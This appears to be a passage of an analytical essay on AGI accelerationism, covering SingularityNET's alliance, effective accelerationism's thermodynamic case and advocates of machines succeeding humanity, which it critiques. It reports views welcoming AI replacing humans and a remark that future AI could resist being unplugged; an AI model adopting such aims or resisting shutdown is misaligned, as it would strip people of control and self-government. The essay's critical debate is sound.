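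In the same essay, from 2026, he puts more weight on who will control AGI. He doesn't think anyone should trust a single party with the first human-level machine, "including my own sweet self". He expects that if one faction can capture AGI infrastructure, one will, and he cites OpenAI's move from a non-profit to a commercial company as evidence. OpenAI's history shows that the need for money can override a founding promise. But publishing software doesn't give everyone the computers to run it, so a few rich companies could still dominate an open system.

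### SingularityNET and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017 as a decentralised network where developers could offer AI services and users could pay for them with a cryptocurrency, AGIX. In March 2024, SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with Fetch.ai, which makes software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which works on data sharing. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, holders of AGIX and Ocean's token could exchange them for Fetch.ai's token, FET, at fixed rates. The partners renamed FET "ASI" but did not create a new token, and most exchanges still list it as FET. CUDOS, a network that supplies computing power, joined the alliance in September 2024.

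Ocean left in October 2025, saying it wanted independent funding and control over its own token. Forkast reports that it also blamed pressure from Fetch.ai. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of unauthorised transfers. The data firm Bubblemaps traced about $120 million worth of FET from Ocean to the exchange Binance or to a private dealer, according to Unchained's *Ocean Protocol accused of dumping 120 million in Fetch.ai tokens*. The transfers alone don't show who was entitled to the tokens, and a lawsuit is pending in New York.

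Blockworks' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Token Transparency Filing* lists Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS as the alliance's remaining members. Holders who commit their FET tokens to the network can vote on its rules. Blockworks found no public evidence that holders are entitled to a share of the network's revenue or can direct the companies behind it. The alliance has therefore decentralised its payment network more than its research.

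A theft in September 2026 exposed another central point of control. A few stolen keys were enough to create tokens, so the network is not yet safe from capture by a single party. The attacker used keys from the alliance's own projects to take FET and create large numbers of counterfeit tokens, making about $2.25 million, according to *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026). Estimates of the counterfeit AGIX range from 260 million to 900 million tokens. Investigators warned afterwards that most of the keys had not been changed.

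The alliance's products are more modest than its name suggests. Fetch.ai's home page, *Search and Discover*, advertises a personal assistant, ASI:One, for booking flights, reserving dinner and managing a calendar. SingularityNET launched open-source AI platforms in November 2025, according to CFOtech's *The Ultimate Guide to Artificial General Intelligence*. SingularityNET also has an AI agent called OmegaClaw. The alliance's planned blockchain, ASI:Chain, was still a test network for developers when Forkast described it.

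### Was Singularity University part of this?

Singularity University, Kurzweil and Diamandis's school for leaders, had a different purpose from SingularityNET, despite the similar name. It prepared people for rapid change and never made earlier AGI its goal. Some of its students may have gone on to speed up AI, but so may graduates of any computer science department. In December 2012 it acquired the Singularity Summit, a conference where people debated superintelligence, from the Institute, but it did not become an AGI laboratory. Kurzweil did work on machines that understand language, but at Google, which he joined that same month.

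### How far did the open projects get?

Goertzel wrote in 2026 that the technical infrastructure exists in "early but scalable form" and that his colleagues are still working toward a full human-level design. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a different paper from the one he presented in Reykjavik, describes a system that its developers redesigned from the ground up, partly so that it could run at a larger scale.

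Large laboratories have meanwhile trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and these models are now used for paid work in many fields. Anthropic reports that they write most of its new code. Nothing SingularityNET or its partners have released is known to have had a comparable effect. However, Hyperon and these models have different aims, and comparing them on shared tests would provide better evidence.

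Goertzel believes the laboratories' approach is reaching diminishing returns. He claims that ten times as much computing power now brings only about a twofold improvement on tests, but he gives no data, and in the same essay he cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how "insane" the pace has become. His more plausible claim is that AGI needs lasting memory and better reasoning, which larger language models alone may not provide. Even if he is right, the large laboratories might add these first. One reader of the essay replied that Anthropic's coding tool already works somewhat like this, by writing out its reasoning as a program, running it and checking the result.

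OmegaClaw combines parts of Hyperon with a language model, so Goertzel's project now builds on the kind of system it was meant to surpass. Hyperon may still supply what language models lack, but Goertzel says the big gain will come only when all its parts work together. That explains the slow progress, but it also makes his theory hard to test before the project succeeds.

He remains optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. He told IT Brief UK that human-level AGI in 2026 was "possible, not probable", and later wrote that it could come within 12 to 18 months but might easily take 36 to 48. He is now setting up another organisation, OpenBGI, with a foundation irrevocably committed to beneficial AGI and a commercial arm to earn money from the software. In 2012 he wanted careful developers to get far ahead while computers were still slow. Now that computers are fast, he is appealing for investors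 and experienced managers to help an open project catch up.

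## What does effective accelerationism argue?

The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) argue that the laws of physics already push matter towards greater intelligence, that markets are part of the same process, and that people should help it along and trust it to adapt. They don't think anyone needs to lead the way to AGI, unlike Goertzel, who wanted an early start so that careful developers could lead. Much of e/acc consists of jokes on social media, but its founders also wrote this argument down in full.

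### From Warwick to Twitter

In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land taught at the University of Warwick in England. He and Sadie Plant were leading members of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a small group that mixed philosophy with science fiction and electronic music. Land drew on a passage in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari proposed going further into the market's upheavals instead of withdrawing from them, to "accelerate the process". He came to see capitalism as a force with its own direction, which would eventually leave humanity behind.

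The name "accelerationism" came later, from an opponent, Benjamin Noys. According to the art journal e-flux, he applied it to thinkers who wanted to break through the limits of capitalism by turning it against itself. He thought this was an exotic form of the old belief that things must get worse before they can get better. Land adopted the word anyway. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he warns readers that they will probably be too slow to think about the subject coherently. Blaze Media says only a small group of devotees can understand his ideas.

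Mark Fisher, another member of the Warwick group, became a critic of capitalism. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes him as saying that accelerationism never meant speeding up everything in capitalism "willy-nilly". He wanted to speed up the changes that capitalism starts but has to hold back, such as desires it can't satisfy. By this account, accelerationists studied machines and markets partly to encourage dissent.

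The founders of e/acc kept Land's view that capitalism is a form of intelligence, crediting him in a footnote. They also kept "hyperstition", the Warwick group's word for an idea that helps to make itself real. They dropped earlier accelerationism's hope of escaping capitalism and most of its dread. Their supporters tend to found companies, and they add to Land's ideas a basis in physics and a duty to help acceleration along.

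The movement began in conversations on Twitter Spaces, a live audio service. In May 2022 four pseudonymous authors published a newsletter about it, and one of them, "Beff Jezos", announced it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The political scientist Samo Burja said that accelerationism was now just a buzzword. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the industry, called the people behind the movement "absolutely bonkers".

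Jezos and bayeslord set out the reasoning behind effective accelerationism in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (10 July 2022). Bayeslord's real name is still not public.

### Beff Jezos and Extropic

In December 2023, the Forbes article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver compared recordings of Verdon and Jezos and found that the voices matched. Few people had known who Jezos was until then (Fortune, 2023).

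Verdon gave his side a few weeks later in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He said reporters had searched financial filings and his private Facebook account and contacted his investors, and that he confirmed his identity because they had him cornered. Forbes told him publication was in the public interest. He had just reached 50,000 followers and objected that people now knew where to apply pressure to silence him.

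Verdon had started the account while working at X, Google's secretive laboratory for ambitious projects, because he felt that restrictions on what he could say were also limiting what he could think. He also wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his status. That was fair, since an argument's merit doesn't depend on its author's job. But he was campaigning against AI regulation while founding an AI hardware company, and readers had a reason to want to know that.

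Verdon founded the company, Extropic, with Trevor McCourt in 2022. It raised 14.1 million dollars in its first large round of funding. Extropic designs chips for what Verdon calls thermodynamic computing. An ordinary chip uses energy to hold each bit at 0 or 1, and it has to calculate any random number a program needs. In Extropic's circuits, the natural jitter of electrons makes a bit flicker between 0 and 1, and the designer controls the odds of each. Many AI models draw large numbers of random samples, so hardware that produces them using little energy could save a lot of power.

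Verdon speaks of "10,000 times more intelligence per watt". The company's researchers published a similar figure in 2025, but they estimated it for a simple image-generating test, so it is weak evidence about the large language models that use most of the power today.

### The argument from thermodynamics

In outline, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* runs as follows:

1. Matter rearranges itself into forms that capture more free energy (energy able to do work) and convert it into entropy (roughly, waste heat and disorder). Futures that contain more of these forms are exponentially more likely.
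2. Life is one such form. Living things copy themselves because more copies use up free energy faster, and evolution is a special case of the same rule.
3. Intelligence helps living things recognise patterns that lead to resources.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made up of many agents. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, so it is a form of intelligence too.
5. Higher intelligence will continue to spread, and it doesn't have to be biological.
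6. People should therefore speed the process up, following "the will of the universe", and let markets adapt to whatever comes.

Jezos and bayeslord call the end point the technocapital singularity. AGI matters to them as the next and largest step towards it. They welcome non-human minds, a view that is part of the wider argument over whether machines should succeed humanity.

Effective accelerationists defend markets partly by criticizing central regulation. They argue that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system and receive incomplete information, some of which is lost as reports travel up the hierarchy. They also argue that a central authority fails everywhere at once if the people at the top become corrupt, and that regulators tend to make things uniform, which removes the variety a system needs to adapt.

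### How far up the Kardashev scale?

Supporters of e/acc measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 with three types, and Carl Sagan later turned it into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that number is 13.3, so K is about 0.73. A civilisation at K = 1 uses 10¹⁶ watts, 500 times as much as we do, and one at K = 2 uses 10²⁶ watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output.

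Because the scale is logarithmic, closing the remaining gap of 0.27 requires about a 500-fold increase in energy use. If energy use grows by 2% a year, close to its recent pace, reaching K = 1 takes ln 500 / ln 1.02, or about 314 years. At 10% a year, which no large economy has kept up for long, it takes 65 years.

Heat is another obstacle. If people generated 10¹⁶ watts on Earth from nuclear fusion, the waste heat would be about 20 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, several times the heating that human greenhouse gases cause now. So a civilisation at K = 1 would have to live largely on sunlight or move its industry into space. Verdon prefers space and hopes to move computing to a swarm of satellites around the Sun.

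The Kardashev scale also measures something different from what Verdon says he wants. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu, Verdon called more intelligence for civilisation "the ultimate good", which he calculated by multiplying total power by intelligence per watt. By that measure, a country that doubled the efficiency of its computers would make as much progress as one that doubled its power supply, but only the second would move up the Kardashev scale. If Extropic's chips worked as well as he hopes and demand for computing stayed the same, they would slightly lower K.

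### Does physics favour intelligence?

Jezos and bayeslord base their claim about matter on the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies how lifelike behaviour can arise in inanimate matter, and on what they call the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No theorem has that name. They have conflated three related results: Jarzynski's equality, Crooks's fluctuation theorem and the older fluctuation–dissipation theorem.

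Crooks's theorem comes closest to what they need. It compares the chance that a process happens with the chance that the same process happens in reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

ΔS is the total entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a process produces entropy equal to 10k, its reversal is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely. This explains why a burnt match never turns back into a fresh one, but not whether anyone will strike the match. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that arrangements of matter that are better at acquiring energy and giving off heat are "exponentially more likely", but the exponential in this formula compares a process with its own reversal, not with other possible futures.

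In a 2015 article on what he called dissipative adaptation, England did compare how likely different outcomes are. In his equation, the likelihood of an outcome depends on its energy, how easily the system can reach it, and how much work the system absorbs and loses as heat on the way there. A form of matter that would burn energy very fast may therefore never appear, because the system has no way to reach it. In later computer simulations by England and his colleagues, some chemical networks settled into states finely tuned to draw energy from their surroundings, while others settled into ordinary states. The effect seems to be real under some conditions, but that is a much weaker claim than a law that governs all matter, and none of these simulations produced anything intelligent.

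Verdon gave a simpler example on the podcast when he said that people produce far more heat than a rock of the same mass. This is true, but a bonfire produces far more heat than a person. Seventy kilograms of dry wood that burns away in an hour gives off nearly 300 kilowatts, while a person of that weight gives off about 100 watts. Verdon could reasonably reply that the fire goes out, while the person goes looking for more food. But that would mean the ability to last and find fuel matters more than the rate of heat production, and biologists already explain that ability by natural selection.

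Natural selection doesn't reliably lead to intelligence either. For most of Earth's history all life was microscopic, and bacteria still thrive without brains. Only one lineage has built computers. Intelligence is clearly an advantage in some circumstances, and ours may be among them. Thermodynamics allows intelligence to develop but doesn't make it a general tendency.

### Can markets be trusted to adapt?

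The case for markets doesn't depend on this physics. Economists such as Friedrich Hayek argued long ago that no planner can gather what millions of buyers and sellers know. Verdon and bayeslord's complaint about regulators is a version of that argument, and it is the most persuasive part of their case.

Effective accelerationists strengthen their argument with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half the firms in a market grow by 20% a year and the other half don't grow at all. Average growth starts at 10%. A year later it is 10.9%, because the growing firms now make up a larger share of the market. If every firm had grown by 10%, average growth would have stayed at 10%.

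But the theorem assumes that the population survives its failures. A market can survive the loss of a thousand firms, but a mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI might affect everyone. Hsu raised this with Verdon in the Manifold interview, suggesting that worried people would accept as much variety as possible if someone cut the risk of the worst outcomes for humanity. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because great inventions also come from the rare extremes.

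This answer is too strong. Fire codes have prevented many disasters without stopping architects from inventing new kinds of building. Verdon also compared caution about AI to keeping savings out of the stock market, so that they are safe but don't grow. Investors do well from risk when they can survive a loss. Suppose a bet doubles your money nine times in ten and otherwise takes all of it. If you stake everything you have on it ten times in a row, you will multiply your money 357-fold on average, but you have a 65% chance of ending with nothing.

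Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, pressed Verdon on similar points in a long debate on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk early in 2024. Leahy asked whether governments should ban any technology, and they discussed leaded petrol and whether it would be wise to publish the designs of an F-16 fighter jet. Verdon stressed growth, a balance of power between competitors and the danger of handing control to institutions that adapt slowly. Leaded petrol is a hard case for him. Companies sold it profitably for decades while it damaged children's brains, and because most of the harm fell on people other than the buyers, companies and buyers had little reason to stop until governments banned it.

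Verdon has since softened his position slightly, telling Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important. He reasons that because little information reaches those at the top, they should impose only a few simple controls, much as a central bank sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He accepts that AI might eventually need some regulation, but thinks it is best to have none for now.

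### Why help the universe?

Even if matter did tend towards intelligence, it would not follow that anyone should help. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers often move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. A reader of the e/acc notes made the same objection with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer, but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. He explains to you how nitrogen moves through soil. His science may be sound, but it gives you no reason to let her die.

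England himself has resisted using his physics to settle such questions. When the novelist Dan Brown built a plot around England's theory in 2017, England replied in the Wall Street Journal that the language of physics can't express everything worth saying about human life.

Verdon answers Hume's problem by explaining human values as crude measurements of something physical. He told Manifold that pain signals that you may be about to die, and that pleasure and pain are biased estimates of how likely you are to persist. So he proposes aiming at persistence directly. He also thinks people who aim at pleasure end up with slot machines and addictive videos.

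Where a feeling came from doesn't determine what it is worth. Parents probably love their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants, but a couple who adopt aren't making a mistake by loving a child who doesn't carry their genes. Maximising energy use can also conflict with persistence, since a civilisation that burns through its resources as fast as possible may not last long. Verdon has at different times named energy capture, persistence and intelligence as the thing to maximise.

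Verdon hopes to clarify this argument in scientific papers with colleagues of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who describes living things as systems that try to avoid being surprised by their surroundings. Friston also uses the term "free energy", but for a statistical quantity that, in his theory, organisms reduce. Verdon wants civilisation to capture the free energy in fuel and sunlight. He says the two are connected, and he will have to explain how in the papers.

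Verdon sums up his most practical reason to help in the slogan "accelerate or die". He argues that groups that adopt new technology will outcompete those that don't, so anyone who wants their family, company or ideas to have a future should keep up. This reason appeals to what people already want, so Hume's objection doesn't apply to it. Verdon also says that being an accelerationist gives a person a literal evolutionary advantage.

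Hsu joked in the same conversation that people who disagree can always join the Amish, the Christian communities in North America that refuse much modern technology. The Amish are an awkward example for Verdon because they show that a group can succeed in evolutionary terms without being enthusiastic about technology. They have large families and their numbers double roughly every twenty years, while birth rates in most rich, technologically advanced countries are too low to replace the population. But the Amish depend on a modern state to protect them, so they don't show that a whole country could safely stop adopting new technology.

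Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects to the slogan on other grounds, because it presents technology as an inevitable force and asks people to subordinate their dignity to it. The claim of inevitability is also hard to reconcile with campaigning for speed. Verdon told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress, and then described a world government that would stifle it so thoroughly that he would rather die than live under it. His belief in hyperstition raises the same problem, because if pessimists can bring about a worse future by expecting one, physics hasn't settled which future we get. His position makes most sense as a claim about the very long run, in which people can't stop progress permanently but can cause a great deal of suffering along the way. On that reading, the case for speed has to rest on the suffering that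 delay would cause rather than on thermodynamics.

### What would selection keep?

A process that selects for growth might eventually discard everything people care about. In 2022, Jezos and bayeslord considered one version of this worry, that the future might fill up with "zombie" machines, which are intelligent but have no inner experience. They replied that such machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones, but offered no evidence. Selection will tend to keep consciousness if it helps a mind find resources and remove it if it only uses energy, and nobody knows which is true.

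Verdon's own examples suggest that selection keeps many things he dislikes. He complained to Hsu that in every species a parasitic class learns to exploit the cooperation of others. Parasites are common because they are good at capturing energy from their hosts. The addictive videos he blames on the pursuit of pleasure came from companies competing for customers in a free market.

When Hsu asked what he says to people who don't want humans to disappear, he said he understands the wish, but thinks that every group wants to persist and that one should view the contest between them from outside. He doubts that humans can stay the same, since their genes and ideas would drift even if they switched off every machine. He expects many kinds of descendant, including people who edit their genes with the help of AI and people who merge with machines, and hopes for a partnership in which neither side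 lives off the other. He points to trade as a model, because it can turn self-interest into something close to altruism.

Trade works that way only while each side needs the other. Fox and Shulman raised this worry about superintelligence, and Verdon doesn't answer it. He does say that present systems have little interest in their own survival, because they start up, read their notes, do some work and shut down. If that changes, he thinks people who threaten to unplug machines or bomb data centres will provoke the conflict they fear. He may be right that threats would make things worse. But developers are working hard on AI that remembers and pursues long projects, and his own movement wants the change that he says would make such threats dangerous. Mother Jones concluded in 2023 that e/acc leaves the role of humans unresolved, and Verdon doesn't resolve it in the 2026 interview.

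### A movement without members

E/acc has no formal membership, so nobody knows how many people belong to it. Supporters add "e/acc" to their names on X and argue with "decels" and "doomers", their words for people who want to slow AI down. Mother Jones described the movement as a collection of very confident tweets, group chats and Substack posts. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés compared the technology world's ideologies to fast fashion, with e/acc as the trend that followed effective altruism.

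Effective accelerationism was influential because powerful people in technology paid attention to it. Baker-White counted several dozen prominent supporters in Silicon Valley by the end of 2023. Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto that October made a related case for speed, called Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up school Y Combinator, called him "brother". Sam Altman joked with him online, and Elon Musk praised his memes.

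The tone was deliberate. Verdon told Manifold that he created Jezos as a character. He believed that X's algorithm rewarded extremes, so he took the position furthest from the prevailing worry about AI. A hundred short posts a day also reached far more people than one careful essay. His own opinions were more moderate, so his tweets are a poor guide to what he thinks. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, whom Fortune lists among the critics, wrote in October 2023 that treating so much of society with contempt would turn people against growth.

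By 2026 Verdon had changed his approach. In the Manifold interview, he said he now wanted real discussions with people who worry about AI. He gave the interview at Manifest, a conference held at a Berkeley venue where such people gather. He also said that former pessimists write to tell him he rescued them from despair, and that some have since started companies. Hsu shares much of Verdon's outlook and rarely pushed back hard.

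Verdon said of the fight against heavy regulation, "And we won, right? At least for now," though he thought the trend might already be reversing. He describes himself as aligned with the Trump administration and credits e/acc with creating a body of opinion that balanced the fear of AI. The movement did make it respectable in Silicon Valley to ask openly for speed. It is harder to tell how much of the change in policy it caused, because investors and AI companies with far more money were asking for the same thing.

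## Do some of these groups want machines to succeed humanity?

Some do. The founders of effective accelerationism want intelligence to move into machines and want people to start working on that now. Other advocates of succession, in which machines replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, mostly ask people to accept it or prepare for it. The argument both groups share is a good reason to treat conscious machines decently, if any ever exist, but it is a much weaker reason to let them replace us and almost no reason to hurry the process.

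### Who welcomes succession, and who wants it soon?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. According to You On AI's *Mind Children*, an online guide to the concept, he expected them to inherit the earth within a century or two and carry human culture with them. He wanted people to feel what parents feel when a gifted child surpasses them. Moravec was predicting this succession and asking people to accept it, not to speed it up.

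Hugo de Garis, who was directing an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, predicted in *The Artilect War* that people would split over whether to build "artilects", machines of godlike intelligence. He called those who would build them Cosmists and those who would oppose them Terrans. A third group, the Cyborgs, would try to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains. His Cosmists point out that a person lives about 80 years in a universe billions of years old, and they see humanity as a stepping stone to a higher being. They also think curiosity, profit and military rivalry will make artilects unavoidable.

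De Garis supported this with a calculation. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and each connection signals at most ten times a second, which makes 10¹⁶ bits a second. A handheld device that switched single atoms could process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, 10²⁴ times as many. But switching speed isn't the same as intelligence, and De Garis himself noted that the supercomputers of the time were close to the brain's rate and still far from intelligent. He also expected a war between Cosmists and Terrans to kill billions of people, and he called for debate rather than haste. "Privately, I am a Cosmist," he wrote in *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), but in public he admitted to mixed feelings.

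Nick Land, whose ideas the founders of e/acc adapted, seems to welcome the end of humanity. Science and Culture Today quotes a June 2026 essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, who writes that Land finds joy in the thought that nothing human will survive the near future. By this second-hand account, Land favours speed but expects capitalism to provide it, and thinks people can only get out of the way.

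Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to create reinforcement learning (training an AI by trial and reward), makes a more careful case. He gave it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in four steps:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

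Sutton concludes that succession, either to AI or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable, though it could go well or badly. The weakest step in his argument is the fourth, that the most intelligent beings end up with power. The most intelligent people seldom run countries, although humans as a species did take over from the other apes. Which comparison fits AI depends on how far its intelligence exceeds ours and whether it seeks power.

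Even if all four steps hold, inevitability is no reason for enthusiasm. Yet Sutton's *The future of AI* (2026) presents AI as the universe's inevitable next big step, and he wants people to meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He opposes centralised control based on fear, so he wouldn't slow AI down, but he isn't in a hurry either. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades and calls the outcome an "unalloyed good".

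Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm, openly wants machines to succeed humanity, but he doesn't want it to happen as soon as possible. He thinks the aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He accepts some regulation, according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, and he has told a reporter that his circle would, if anything, slow AI down to make sure it is heading in the right direction.

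The founders of e/acc want machines to succeed humanity soon. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular allegiance to biology. They write that intelligence must move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars, and that working directly on this is one of the best ways to help civilisation grow. Jezos considered himself a "post-humanist", though under his real name, Verdon, he now talks more about partnership with machines.

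### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

Most of these positions rest on the argument that a being matters because of its intelligence or consciousness, and that its species is no more relevant than its skin colour. Machines could have far more of these qualities than we do, so on this view anyone who still prefers humans is prejudiced, or "speciesist", a word borrowed from animal advocates. Jezos and bayeslord compare human-centred morality to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Sutton warns against "entitlement", the feeling that things should always go our way because we were here first. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

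The argument is right that it would be wrong to torment a machine that could suffer, whatever it was made of. But the phrase "intelligence or consciousness" combines two very different things. Chess programs beat every human player, but hardly anyone would call a universe full of them playing each other forever a good one. If intelligence isn't enough, the argument depends on the machines being conscious.

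Having more of something valuable also doesn't entitle a being to take another's place. Adults understand more than babies, but no one thinks this gives them any right over babies' lives. De Garis describes a universe with a trillion trillion stars, where machines could flourish without displacing anyone on Earth.

Favouring one's own isn't always prejudice, either. A mother can save her own child first without thinking other children are worth less. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to humanity in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. If a human agreed to help them, he thought, the rest of us could fairly ask whose side that person was on. Such loyalty wouldn't excuse abusing the aliens, but it seems enough to justify refusing to be replaced.

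Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has adopted the insult "human chauvinism" as the name for his own view. He argued at Harvard in October 2026 that people are justified in keeping control of civilisation because they built it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* accepts his conclusion but finds little in the lecture about what would make a human-run world good. The complaint is fair, because "we built it" sounds rather like the "we were here first" argument that Sutton rejects. A better reason is that people want to go on living and to govern themselves, which would count even if they had arrived last.

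Patel raised a different objection after Sutton suggested that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them. The Nazis were human, Patel said, and we would still worry about handing them the future. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the world already and that humanity's record is poor. But people with little influence usually want more, and humanity's poor record is a reason to ask what its replacement would be like.

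### Would the successors be conscious?

Nobody knows whether machines could be conscious. Some theories tie consciousness to what a system does with information, so the right software could have it. Integrated information theory ties it to the physical structure of the hardware, and its supporters conclude that an ordinary computer would have almost none even while simulating a human brain perfectly. Asking the machine doesn't settle the question, because language models learn from people's descriptions of their feelings and can reproduce them whether or not they feel anything.

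Jezos and bayeslord gave two reasons not to worry about "zombies", beings that are highly intelligent but unconscious. They supposed that consciousness appears by itself once an intelligence is large and complex enough, so zombies couldn't exist. They also claimed that zombies would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but this matters only if zombies can exist, which the first reason rules out. One reader of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, an essay about the movement, identified the second claim as a central crux, meaning that the whole disagreement may depend on it.

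For that claim to hold, at least four things would have to be true:

- Consciousness changes what a mind does. Evolution can't favour an experience that makes no difference to behaviour.
- No unconscious mechanism does the same job as cheaply.
- Machines can have consciousness at all.
- Conscious and unconscious machines compete for long enough that the better design wins, instead of the one that started first.

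Some evidence for the first comes from people with blindsight. Damage to the visual part of the brain leaves them unaware of objects in part of their field of view, yet they can often guess where those objects are. They do worse than people with normal sight and seldom act on this information unprompted, which suggests that awareness is useful. But the damage also destroys a lot of ordinary visual processing, so the missing awareness may not be the reason they do worse. And even if awareness helps a human brain, an engineer may find another way to do the same job, just as calculators do arithmetic better than we do and show no sign of an inner life.

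Even a small advantage decides the outcome over a long period. If conscious and unconscious machines start in equal numbers, and the unconscious ones gain 5% on the others every year, they will outnumber the conscious ones by about 130 to one after a century. If Jezos and bayeslord are wrong about which kind has the advantage, the competition they want to speed up would remove consciousness from the world.

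### Would they keep anything worth keeping?

Intelligence alone doesn't make a mind benevolent, so advocates of succession need another reason to expect that machines will preserve what we value. The economist Robin Hanson suggests inheritance as that reason. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026), he argues that AIs are literally our descendants, because in general evolutionary theory a descendant is anything that an earlier thing causes to exist, that resembles it, and that tends to produce similar things in turn. AIs already absorb as much of our culture as they can, and he expects them to absorb more.

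Hanson admits that this definition also counts novels as descendants, as well as the pebbles that a kicked pebble knocks forward. He therefore ranks descendants, and considers those most worth indulging to be the ones that inherit the most from us, need our support, seem likely to spread, and do the least harm to our other descendants. Our children are among those other descendants, so machines that pushed them aside would rank low by his own standard. One reader objected that people care about particular human beings and about humanity, and rarely about descendants as such.

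Machines that inherit our culture may not keep it. Sutton expects AIs to design other AIs, which could then change in ways and at speeds that biology doesn't allow. Patel suggested first giving them sound values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, much as parents teach their children without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. If there aren't, his view of the outcome as an unalloyed good is hard to defend. Faggella at least recognises the problem by insisting on a worthy successor, but somebody would have to judge its worth before giving it power, and people couldn't fully understand the mind they were judging.

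### Who could agree to it?

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Succession could hardly meet this condition. His own argument begins with the fact that nobody can decide for all of humanity, which means nobody can consent for it either. De Garis attributes this objection to his Terrans, who accuse the Cosmists of supreme selfishness because hostile artilects would also kill people who never wanted them.

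De Garis used to ask his audiences to vote on whether to build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe out humanity. The results usually fell between 60/40 in favour and 60/40 against. People who attend a talk about godlike machines are not a fair sample, and even a real majority would be risking the lives of a minority who had nowhere else to go. *Obsolete*, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, makes the more basic objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build AGI at all.

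Consent is easier to imagine if the change is slow. People could decide one by one whether to add machine parts to their brains, as the Cyborgs want to, and those who refused could live on undisturbed. That would take time, and the people who refused would need protection. Someone who takes consent seriously therefore has a reason to oppose haste, even if they would welcome the result.

### How common is the view?

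Open support for succession seems to be rare, though no representative survey appears to have measured it. About 100 people attended a symposium that Faggella held in San Francisco in 2025, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025) in Today's General Counsel. At another symposium, in New York that September, the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool for people. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson, according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity* in Vox's newsletter. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also thinks few people hold the belief, but he says they hold very influential positions, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

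The most famous example comes from other people's accounts of what Google co-founder Larry Page said. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing at a 2015 birthday party for Elon Musk that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk has often said that Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Both accounts may be accurate, but Musk now runs a company that competes with Google.

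Critics sometimes also count Sam Altman among those who want machines to succeed humanity. In 2017 he guessed that humans would either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. One of the mergers he described was becoming close friends with a chatbot, so Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* goes too far when it takes even the merger to mean human extinction. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, treats this statement as an attempt to calm the public.

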